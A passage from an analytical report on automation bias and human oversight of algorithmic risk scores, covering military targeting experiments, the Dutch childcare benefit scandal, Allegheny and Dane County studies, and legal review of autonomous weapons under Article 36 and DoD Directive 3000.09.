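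An Australian experiment came closer to the decision to shoot a person. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to cover soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In 12 clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared with a gun or a harmless object such as a camera, and the trainee could click a mouse to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

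Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The researchers had warned that the labels could be wrong, so some trainees may have ignored them. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the longer account by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports that only four of the 81 trainees had combat experience.

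Because the trainees ignored the labels, they did not follow the machine's mistakes, but they also failed to use its correct warnings. In one set of clips, they decided correctly much less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. The errors in the camera clips were wrongful shots, and accurate labels did not measurably reduce them.

People may defer to machine advice mainly when they can't check it, which could explain much of the variation in the experiments' results. In the robot experiment, the evidence had disappeared before the advice arrived, and people followed the advice in most disagreements. In the Australian experiment, the stranger stayed on the screen and the labels had no clear effect. Other differences between the experiments could also be responsible. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a high rating based on months of phone data is closer to the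 participants in the robot experiment.

### Explanations, time and forced judgement

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. But across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem without help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that different explanations changed how often people relied on an AI's predictions, with no corresponding change in the accuracy of their decisions.

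The distinction matters for targeting, although these were not targeting tasks. "This man changed phones four times" explains a score but doesn't help an officer judge whether the man is a fighter. If a current photograph of a proposed target showed a playground, the officer could see the mistake directly.

Having more time also seems to help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on medical image assessment, measured how far 28 people moved towards an AI's answer, on a scale from 0 (keeping their own estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's). The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The rise is small, but the time limits in an experiment are mild compared with those a Patriot crew faces. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medicine, summarises research indicating that people rely more on AI if they have had little time to look at the case before the advice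 arrives, and follow it less blindly if they have enough time afterwards.

Designers can also add a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts automatic acceptance of advice, such as requiring users to record their own answer first or to say why the machine might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that earlier research found such steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but that users often found the most effective ones frustrating. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

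Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing such methods for life-or-death decisions. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and still reversed it in most disagreements. An independent first answer therefore gives little protection if people can't then check who is right. It does leave a record of the disagreement, which an army could treat as doubt that someone must resolve before a strike. This would fit the legal presumption of civilian status, but it would take time and sometimes let a real target escape.

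Better software could also make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The advice was wrong about half the time in both the robot and the aircraft experiments, so these experiments don't show how people respond when errors are rare.

Better software can still save lives overall, even if reviewers trust it more and catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a program gets 20 labels in 100 wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors, so ten get through. If a better program gets four wrong and reviewers catch one, three get through.

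### Changed answers and eroded judgement

The students in the robot experiment identified 72 percent of targets correctly before hearing the robot's advice. The advice led them to abandon some correct answers, but nothing in the results suggests that it made them worse at identifying the next target.

The more serious claim, which Dobos and colleagues discuss as "moral deskilling", is that soldiers who repeatedly leave ethical decisions to software will become worse at making them. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it. The cadet survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to test soldiers' unaided judgement before and after months of using the software, and compare them with similar soldiers who had not used it.

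People may defer to a label because they can't check it, or because they have lost the skill of identifying targets. Either problem can get someone killed, but the remedies differ. People who can't check a label need better evidence and more time. Those who have lost the skill need regular practice at identifying targets without the software, and more evidence won't help them much if they no longer know how to weigh it.

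These experiments also begin after someone has chosen the question that participants answer. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow the options before a commander knows there is a choice to make. For example, a reviewer may carefully assess ten buildings on a screen without ever seeing the evidence for leaving all ten alone.

The number of decisions also matters, and Shereshevsky considers it a more profound risk than automation bias, though he bases this on theory, not experiments. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often attacked less partly because they could find only a limited number of targets. In his example, human analysts identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day. Officers could check all 50 properly each day and still cause far more destruction than the analysts' list would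 have allowed.

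## Risk scores in courts, child protection and welfare

Tax offices, child-protection agencies and courts also use software to sort people by risk. Their decisions affect real people, unlike those in the experiments, and researchers can often find out later whether a label was right. That makes it easier to see which part of a system failed and whether human supervision helped.

### Dutch parents labelled as fraudsters

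The Dutch state pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. According to NL Times (2020), from 2012 the tax authorities regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution. The authorities stopped these parents' benefits without giving reasons and demanded back the money already paid.

They also used a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as a self-learning algorithm that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that one input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and that applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. Nationality is not evidence that a particular form is wrong. Even if foreign applicants made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in their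 second language, the model would have directed the strictest checks at the people who most needed help.

NL Times reports that officials also treated dual nationality as suspicious. The model presumably classified parents with Dutch and another citizenship as Dutch, so this suspicion probably came from people or from other checks.

The model was designed to find inaccurate applications, but the authorities treated inaccuracy as fraud. Suppose it flags 100 applications, 60 of them contain an error, and five of those errors are deliberate. The model has correctly flagged 60 inaccurate applications, but if officials treat all 60 applicants as fraudsters, they are wrong about 55 of them. Lavender's developers reportedly created a similar problem when they counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives.

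The model's share of the damage is hard to determine. Amnesty International's press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes the false accusations to the algorithmic system. Amnesty's Q&A about its report instead calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The second description fits the evidence better, because the strict rules would have ruined families even if officials had picked them at random.

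According to Amnesty, the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, most from low-income families. About 69,500 parents later applied for compensation. By the end of 2025 the government had paid more than €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 for each parent it recognised as a victim, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

### Why nobody corrected the labels

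The scandal brought down the Dutch government, and parliament held two inquiries. The first inquiry's report, *Unprecedented injustice*, traces the focus on fraud to 2009 and a tougher policy to the coalition agreement of 2010. The second inquiry, into how the scandal could have happened, led to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), which blames all three branches of government.

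Parliament had passed laws that erased the distinction between a mistake and deliberate misuse, and some of their defects lasted for almost two decades because legislators did not want to fix them. An official who applied such a law correctly would still call a careless parent a fraudster. Financial incentives also discouraged officials from reconsidering their decisions. Agencies had made large cuts and justified their anti-fraud work by the benefits it would recover, which gave them a reason to look for more fraud "even where none existed". The Israeli officers described a similar incentive when they spoke of pressure to find more targets.

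The inquiry found that the administrative courts, which should have been independent, knew how devastating the policy was and still failed to protect people. It also found that legislators had already restricted people's access to justice. A parent could therefore lose even with a human caseworker and a human judge, because both applied the same harsh rule.

Government bodies also made the harm worse by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores. The inquiry warned that the underlying patterns persisted, and in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times.

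### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Staff on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better with a faulty tool. They decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to calculate the risk that the authorities will remove each child from home and the risk that someone will report the family again. It converts each risk to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the highest score for any child in the case. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen marks an investigation as mandatory, though a supervisor can approve an exception.

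After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs. A parent who had had a lot of earlier contact with the authorities might be shown as having had none. Most of the displayed scores were right or close to right, but some were far off.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. They left out cases where staff had no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate.

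| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory investigation, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation, shown only because of miscalculation | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, all other cases | About 30% |

Staff were much more likely to investigate when the tool had understated the risk. If they had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated the same share of cases whether the displayed score was right or wrong. When a high-risk child's displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, staff investigated about as often as they did in cases that the screen marked as mandatory.

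The staff still paid attention to the tool. After the launch, they investigated 71 percent of the cases that correctly calculated scores would have marked as mandatory, up from 58 percent of comparable cases before. They continued to investigate around 45 percent of all reports, so the tool seems to have changed which families they chose.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well largely because they had other information. They had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child. They could open the county's records system, where the entries that had reached the tool as zeros were still correct, and had time to read them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret a family's history without a score. The study looked back at ordinary decisions and could not vary these conditions one by one, so it cannot show which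 mattered most. It also does not show how well staff who have always worked with the score would do.

The result is less reassuring for targeting, where a score that is too high can lead to a civilian being killed. Staff corrected scores that were too low more consistently than scores that were too high. For the high scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found clear evidence of such corrections only near the top of the scale, and even there staff went ahead with 57 percent of the investigations that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory.

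Second, staff may not have known they were compensating for the fault. An employee who hears a calm caller describe a minor problem may decline to investigate without suspecting that the score is wrong. This spares that family a needless investigation but doesn't fix the database. The tool showed only a score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, or persuaded staff that they no longer needed to check the original records.

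### A randomised trial in Dane County

The Allegheny study compares staff decisions with the tool's correct score, which is only a prediction. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a score improved decisions, using what arrested people later did as the measure. Shortly after an arrest, a judge or other judicial officer decides whether to release the person on a signature, without payment, or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again, and flags a high risk of violence. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly selected the half of hearings in which the judicial officer would see the assessment.

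*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the latest published analysis, covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. The figures in the table come from a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses the same data.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and recommendation agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
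| Recommendation was harsher | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The score therefore had a modest effect on who had to pay, and almost none on how many people did.

To find out whether the new decisions were better, the researchers had to solve what statisticians call the selective labels problem. If a judge requires cash bail and the man stays out of trouble, nobody knows whether he would also have stayed out of trouble on a simple signature. Randomisation offers a way round this. Let *q* be the share of people who would be rearrested if released on a signature. It should be the same in both halves of the trial, because chance decided who went into each. Let *B* be the share who get cash bail, and *m* the share whom the judge releases on a signature and the police then rearrest. The researchers can observe both *B* and *m*.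 Then:

- wrongful releases = m
- correct cash bail decisions = q − m
- unnecessary cash bail decisions = B − (q − m)
- all errors = B − q + 2m

Nobody can observe *q*, but it cancels out when the researchers subtract the error rate in one half of the trial from the error rate in the other. For example, if *B* stays at 25 percent and the score reduces *m* from 15 to 14 percent, total errors fall by two percentage points, because the judge has required bail from one more person in 100 who would have been rearrested and from one fewer who would not.

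Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement of this kind. The score did not make judges any better at choosing which recommendations to override. But following the recommendation every time would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. On rearrests for any crime, judges deciding without the score did clearly better than the score alone if an unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. Below that ratio, the evidence favoured neither. The researchers also gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, and its decisions were also harsher than the judges'.

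The final report for the county also found no effect on outcomes (summarised in Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Police rearrested 28 percent of people in cases where the score was available and 27 percent in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly. Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The score separated high-risk people from low-risk people rather poorly, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested, so even a perfect prediction would be of little use to a judge.

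*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite disagreement in a related trial in Utah, where judges were generally harsher than the recommendations. In 52.7 percent of cases decided without the score, they required cash bail although the formula would have recommended release, compared with 46.1 percent when they saw the score. Whether seeing it improved their decisions depends on how much harm one thinks unnecessary bail does. The Utah judges worked only from documents, mainly the charges and a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, and heard nothing from the defendant. This may or may not explain their harshness, but it puts them closer than the Dane County judges to the position of an officer reading a target folder.

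### Green's argument about human oversight

Governments often answer worries about such software by promising that a person will make the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, University of Michigan researcher Ben Green (2021) examines 41 laws and policy documents that rely on this promise and sorts them by how much they ask of the human. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can comply by adding someone who approves everything. Fourteen emphasise the official's freedom to disagree. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement but don't define it precisely.

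Green first objects that most research finds people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release, and they do this more often when the defendant is Black.

The second objection is that if people can't catch a system's errors, requiring them to do so gives the public a "false sense of security" and makes it easier to adopt a bad system. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged that a risk score was imperfect but allowed judges to use it in sentencing because they could decide how much weight to give it. When a system fails, its vendor and the agency that bought it can blame the official who approved the result. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the software at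 all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to get public approval.

The Allegheny study is a counterexample, and Green cites it as one. Its staff were ordinary employees under real working conditions, and they overrode many wrong scores. The Dane County results also count against removing the human, since following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled many experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that such experiments may understate what people can do when researchers don't tell them the correct answer after each case, since that feedback helps people get better at judging when to trust the machine.

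This reply weakens Green's claim about what people can do, but it does not justify the policies. Green does not want to leave decisions to the machine, and agrees that an agency should keep human review where evidence supports it. Allegheny staff had the caller's account and correct records, but a rule that only requires that "a human makes the final decision" does not guarantee that reviewers will have either. The Israeli military and the Pentagon's defenders have used much the same sentence about Lavender and Maven. By Green's standard, both militaries would have to show how many false labels their reviewers catch, and neither has published such a figure.

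### Where the comparison with targeting breaks down

Some of this applies directly to war. An army can define its category of targets as carelessly as Dutch legislators defined fraud, and it can reward staff for the number of people they label. An officer reviewing a score will also do better with a separate source of information, as the hotline staff did. But civilian agencies can discover and repair mistakes in several ways that armies mostly cannot.

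The clearest difference between welfare risk scores and military target lists is the chance to appeal. Dutch parents had a poor chance in court for years, but they were alive to keep complaining, and journalists, lawyers and members of parliament could eventually take up their cases. One person told the second inquiry that officials had called them a fraudster and that an appeals tribunal had confirmed this was wrong. People on a target list don't normally know they are on it, and cannot produce a document or a witness to show that the army has mistaken them for someone else.

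Harm from civilian risk scores is also easier to reverse than harm from lethal force, though only partly. A later hearing can lower bail, and a government can refund money and pay compensation. The Dutch payments did not give families back their lost years, and a needless child-protection investigation can frighten a family even if it ends after one visit. Officials can usually still correct something, but a commander who learns that a strike killed the wrong man can only compensate his relatives and try not to repeat the mistake.

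Child protection staff also get more feedback on their decisions than military officers do. When Allegheny staff order an investigation, a social worker visits the family and finds out more. After the tool's launch, 56 percent of investigations ended without the county offering services or linking the report to an open case, which gives the agency some information about its false alarms. It learns less about the reports it dismissed, so its feedback is still incomplete. In war, the attack often destroys the evidence, and under a counting rule like the Obama administration's, officials may record a mistaken killing as a success. Officers who never find out which labels were wrong can't learn when to distrust the software, however experienced they become.

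The selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whose outcomes can be observed, is worse in war. A judge can see what people do after being released, but an army that kills everyone scored above a threshold never learns what those people would have done, and may have little information about the people below it.

A judge also answers a different kind of question, predicting whether someone will commit a crime, while an officer has to decide what a person is or is doing now. Even an excellent prediction will sometimes be wrong because the future isn't settled, but the officer's question has a true answer that someone could in principle discover. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks like the officer's, such as medical diagnosis, and algorithm aversion in predictions about people's future behaviour. Soldiers may therefore be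 less ready to disagree with a score than judges and hotline staff have been.

The time available to decide is the difference that varies most. The hotline staff could read a family's records before deciding, while a Patriot crew has about a minute. But analysts who list suspected militants or fixed sites often have days, and their work is much closer to that of the hotline. At that stage, an army could borrow the Dane County design by hiding the software's score from a random half of its analysts. Before any attack, a separate team would investigate a sample of the people each half had nominated. That team would sometimes be wrong, especially about an enemy trying to hide, but the army would learn whether the score was helping its analysts or only making them agree with it.

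## Legal review of weapons and targets

Armies seldom run trials like the one in Dane County, but their lawyers review the use of force at two points. In a weapons review, before an army fields a weapon, they consider whether soldiers could use it lawfully. In a target review, before an attack, they consider whether that attack would be lawful in the current circumstances. For example, a rifle would pass a weapons review, but shooting a prisoner with it is still a crime.

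Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no outside body checks the result. The Protocol does not bind the United States, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews.

The two reviews can reach different answers about the same weapon. The ICRC explains that a weapon is unlawful by nature if, under normal conditions of use, soldiers cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects. Even if a weapon passes this test, an attack with it can still be indiscriminate, depending on where and how soldiers use it.

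Before a guided missile strike, a lawyer can study the proposed target. An autonomous weapon has no particular target until its sensors find one, so the lawyer has to assess its attacks before anyone activates it, relying heavily on what the weapons review established about how it picks targets. The ICRC argues that each of those attacks legally begins at activation, though it acknowledges that others disagree.

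### An imagined weapons review

Suppose a company offers an army a small armed drone that patrols an area for 20 minutes, labels each person it sees "fighter" or "other", and fires at the fighters. The company intends it for front lines that civilians have left. The reviewer first asks what the software counts as a "fighter". If it counts any adult with a long gun, the category is too coarse, because it includes a wounded rifleman and a medic armed for self-defence. The reviewer could reject the drone at this point. The company then trains the software to label wounded and surrendering soldiers "other".

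It then reports a test on 300 video clips of soldiers surrendering, in which the drone made no errors. When a test of *n* independent cases produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, which for 300 clips is one surrendering soldier in 100. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 clips without an error. The soldiers in the clips were also healthy men acting in daylight, so the test is poor evidence of how the drone would treat an injured man crawling out of a trench at dusk.

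The reviewer also asks for the error rates in each setting. In these invented results, everyone tested was protected from attack.

| Setting | Protected people in the test | Wrongly labelled "fighter" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field, daylight | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Village, daylight | 1,500 | 45 | 3% |
| Village, dusk | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| All settings | 10,000 | 125 | 1.25% |

The company would probably print the 1.25 percent average in its brochure, but that figure mostly reflects where the company filmed. The company could lower it by filming more open fields, without improving the drone. In a village at dusk, the drone would label about 16 out of 200 protected people as fighters.

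Article 36 does not require a state to anticipate every possible misuse of a weapon, but some misuse is easy to foresee. Officers who are short of targets may lower the threshold, as Israeli officers said they did with Lavender, or send the drone into a village because fighters are hiding there. The reviewer could approve the drone only for open ground, and require a locked threshold and a map that prevents soldiers from activating the drone near houses.

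Six months later, the company updates the software. The overall error rate falls from 1.25 to 0.9 percent, but the drone now mislabels 4 percent of surrendering soldiers. A reviewer who saw only the overall rate would approve a drone that had become more dangerous to those soldiers. Software at the front may also change every week. If a full review takes three months, the version in use will be about 13 updates ahead of the one the lawyers examined. The army could handle this by keeping its own set of test clips, testing every update on them, and ordering a full review if any important result gets worse. It would have to keep the clips secret, or the developers could train the software to pass.

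Even good results might not satisfy the ICRC. It holds that using a weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". It also considers weapons that keep learning during an attack likely to be inherently unlawful. The first standard is hard to meet with neural networks because their developers often cannot explain a particular output. Armies accept that artillery shells scatter because they know roughly how widely, and a shell that misses usually lands near its aim point. A network's mistake, however, could affect anyone in the patrol area. Reliable error rates for each setting would answer only part of the ICRC's objection, and only for settings that resemble the tests.

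### Why there is no legal error limit

The reviewer now knows the drone's error rates but has no legal maximum to compare them with. The law of war prohibits directing any attack at civilians, so a treaty could hardly permit armies to attack one civilian in 100. The law does excuse reasonable mistakes, but whether a mistake is reasonable depends on the time, information and alternatives that the attacker had.

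A single limit would also allow very different amounts of harm in different places. A false-positive rate of 1 percent is likely to harm nobody in a trench that contains two medics, but in a market with 2,000 civilians it would put about 20 of them on the target list. And once an army had met a legal limit, it would have less reason to reduce its errors further, even if it could do so easily.

The drawback is that there is no error rate at which a weapon clearly fails review. An army could reduce this problem by choosing its own error limits for each setting, and by showing the same clips to experienced soldiers to see whether the drone makes more mistakes than they do. A drone that did worse than the soldiers would be hard to justify, but matching them would not be enough to make it lawful, because they might do badly too.

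### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive sets out which weapons need extra review. It bans none, although Lawfare describes a widespread misperception, even inside the Pentagon, that it bans certain weapons.

The directive's best-known requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to leave their users with "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define this phrase, but it permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, so the phrase cannot mean that a person must approve every target. A commander might instead exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. The wording is flexible enough to cover both a ship's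 defensive gun and a drone that hunts for targets, but it gives the reviewer little basis for rejecting either. Britain's equivalent, "appropriate human oversight", is just as open to interpretation. *Standard We Have Yet Chosen*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, compares the two phrases and offers draft procedures for units, because official doctrine has not yet supplied any.

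Other parts of the directive are more precise. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Choosing a general class, such as one model of tank, is not enough. The imagined drone is autonomous because "fighter" is a general class.

Three senior officials must approve such a drone before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They must verify that its design accounts for risks to "non-targets", and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change beyond what the original approval covered, it needs a new review.

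Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but still need testing and legal review. These include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that uses lethal force against people. But the exemption for defending bases would probably cover the Patriot, even though its crews killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

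The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, a power that Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons for it and its expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The reviews are mostly kept from the public, so outsiders have little way of knowing whether one has ever stopped a weapon. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon.

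The directive is better suited to catching wrong labels than categories that are too broad. Much of its testing aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. If commanders tell a weapon to attack every member of an organisation, including its rescue workers, killing a rescue worker is intended and may count as a success in testing. Only the legal review would be likely to catch the mistake, and only if the lawyer examined the definition of a member.

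### Software that escapes review

A program like Lavender might not get even this much scrutiny, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and a program that produces a list of names applies no force. If the same code pointed out possible targets to the operator of an armed drone, the directive would cover it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive does not cover it when it runs on a server at headquarters, though its mistakes there can lead to just as many deaths.

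Article 36 may apply more broadly, because it covers "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons. A state could reasonably decide that choosing whom to bomb from a scored list is a new method, and review the scoring program. But it could also decide that people still choose the targets and the program only helps them organise information. Since each state makes this decision for itself, an army that wants to avoid a review can plausibly argue that none is required.

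CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to software that commands weapons, if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close a gap, since a program that orders a drone to fire is as dangerous as one inside the drone. The change would not clearly cover Lavender, because an officer approved each name, even if the approval took 20 seconds. To cover such programs, a rule would have to apply to any software that nominates people for attack, even if a person makes the final decision.

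### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It requires the updated directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", but does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". These requirements differ because an officer with the authority to approve a target can do so in ten seconds, respecting the chain of command but exercising hardly any judgement.

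The memorandum also orders a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems, which could cover decision-support software. Part of the new guidance will be in a classified annex, so the public may not learn how strict it is.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. If the memo merely omitted the requirement, it would not have repealed the directive, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still described the requirement as established policy in June. Officials may nevertheless have taken the omission as a sign of their leaders' priorities.

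A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if its revised autonomous weapons policy sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. He also asked about safeguards for using targeting recommendations from decision-support software, according to *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026).

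The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the human-judgement requirement into law, which would stop the Pentagon from dropping it in a revision. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the committee's bill would also apply the requirement to the use of AI in planning attacks, so it could cover programs that the directive leaves out. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But the bill does not explain what human judgement would look like either, so the requirement would be no easier to apply.

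### A lawyer reads a target file

The directive governs weapons, but most of the wrongly labelled people in the cases so far died in attacks that people had approved. In an army with a proper targeting process, a military lawyer advises the commander before a planned attack. The lawyer does not usually make the decision and has seldom collected any of the evidence.

Suppose a file proposes bombing a man at a warehouse and labels him "supply officer, armed group". The evidence is that his phone has been in contact with two known fighters and has been located at the warehouse four times, and that a drone photograph shows him loading crates into a van. A program has given him a score of 87, and the file includes an estimate that the bomb would kill no bystanders.

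A careful lawyer can find several problems in the file. "Supply officer" may be a civilian role under the ICRC's guidance, so the lawyer asks what the man supplies, to whom, and whether he also fights. The photograph is five weeks old. The casualty estimate assumes an empty building, but the man visits during working hours. The lawyer can send the file back with these questions, and the commander should wait for the answers.

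Other problems are invisible to the lawyer because every statement in the file is true. The file omits that the warehouse also distributes flour, that the man's brother has used the phone since last month, and that another analyst rejected the same nomination in spring, for reasons kept in a different database. The file seems to contain three independent pieces of evidence, and the score adds no separate confirmation because the program calculated it from the same phone records. A lawyer who applies the law correctly to this file will therefore approve an attack on the wrong man.

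The file also omits how the program found him. Suppose it searched 100,000 phones for this pattern of calls and visits. Fifty belong to supply officers, and the pattern fits 40 of them. It also fits about 100 of the other phones by chance, or one in 1,000. The program will produce about 140 equally convincing files, of which only 29 percent concern a supply officer. A lawyer who reads one file at a time cannot discover this, because each looks like the result of a successful investigation.

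The lawyer in the Uruzgan case did better because he could watch the video and ask how far away the vehicles were. A lawyer at Minab who had only the old database entry would have needed a recent photograph rather than more legal training.

### How certain an attacker must be

When a lawyer reviewing a target doubts whether a person is a civilian, the law presumes that they are. How much evidence overcomes this presumption is disputed. The US Law of War Manual reversed its position in 2023 to require American forces to apply the presumption unless the available information "indicates" that the target is a military objective. But "indicates" could describe evidence that makes a person 60 percent likely to be a fighter, or 95 percent.

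The ICRC also accepts that an attacker may act without complete certainty. In its view, an attacker in doubt must assess whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack" in the particular situation. The former adviser to US commanders criticised the 2023 change because some doubt almost always remains. That is a strong objection to a rule under which any doubt forbids an attack, but the ICRC's wording does not go that far. The two sides are closer than they first appear, and they mainly disagree about who should bear the risk when the evidence is mixed.

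A simple calculation shows why a fixed percentage is hard to defend. Let *p* be the chance that a man is a lawful target, *C* the harm of killing him if he is a civilian, and *M* the harm of sparing him if he is a fighter. Attacking does less expected harm than waiting when:

p > C ÷ (C + M)

If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as letting this fighter go, the attacker should be more than 90 percent sure. A junior militant asleep at home might require that much certainty or more. But if the man may be about to detonate a bomb in a crowd, *M* could be three times *C*, and the required certainty falls to 25 percent.

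The second result is troubling, because it would permit soldiers to kill someone who is probably a civilian. The law does not use this formula, and the presumption of civilian status is best understood as a limit on such reasoning. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss are right to question a single threshold for every attack, since a soldier facing a possible bomber cannot investigate as thoroughly as an analyst who has a week. But frightened or hurried attackers tend to exaggerate danger, which is a problem if the standard can fall as low as the danger seems to require. The captain of the Vincennes and the ground commander in Uruzgan both wrongly believed they faced an imminent threat.

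A sensible compromise would always require evidence that the person is more likely than not a lawful target, and much stronger evidence when waiting is safe. A planned strike on a house would then need far more evidence than a shot at an approaching car. Neither the Manual nor the ICRC states the rule in these terms, and soldiers could not calculate *p* precisely. The standard would still give a lawyer a clear question to ask the commander: what would happen if the attack waited until tomorrow?

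### Improving the reviews

Keeping logs is the easiest reform to justify. An army could automatically record who nominated a target, which version of the software scored it, what the threshold was, and how long each reviewer had the file open. These records would help settle the dispute over how long Israeli officers spent on Lavender's targets. But logs are mostly useful to investigators after a strike. They would prevent mistakes only if someone read them during the campaign and had the authority to act, for example when the average review fell to 20 seconds.

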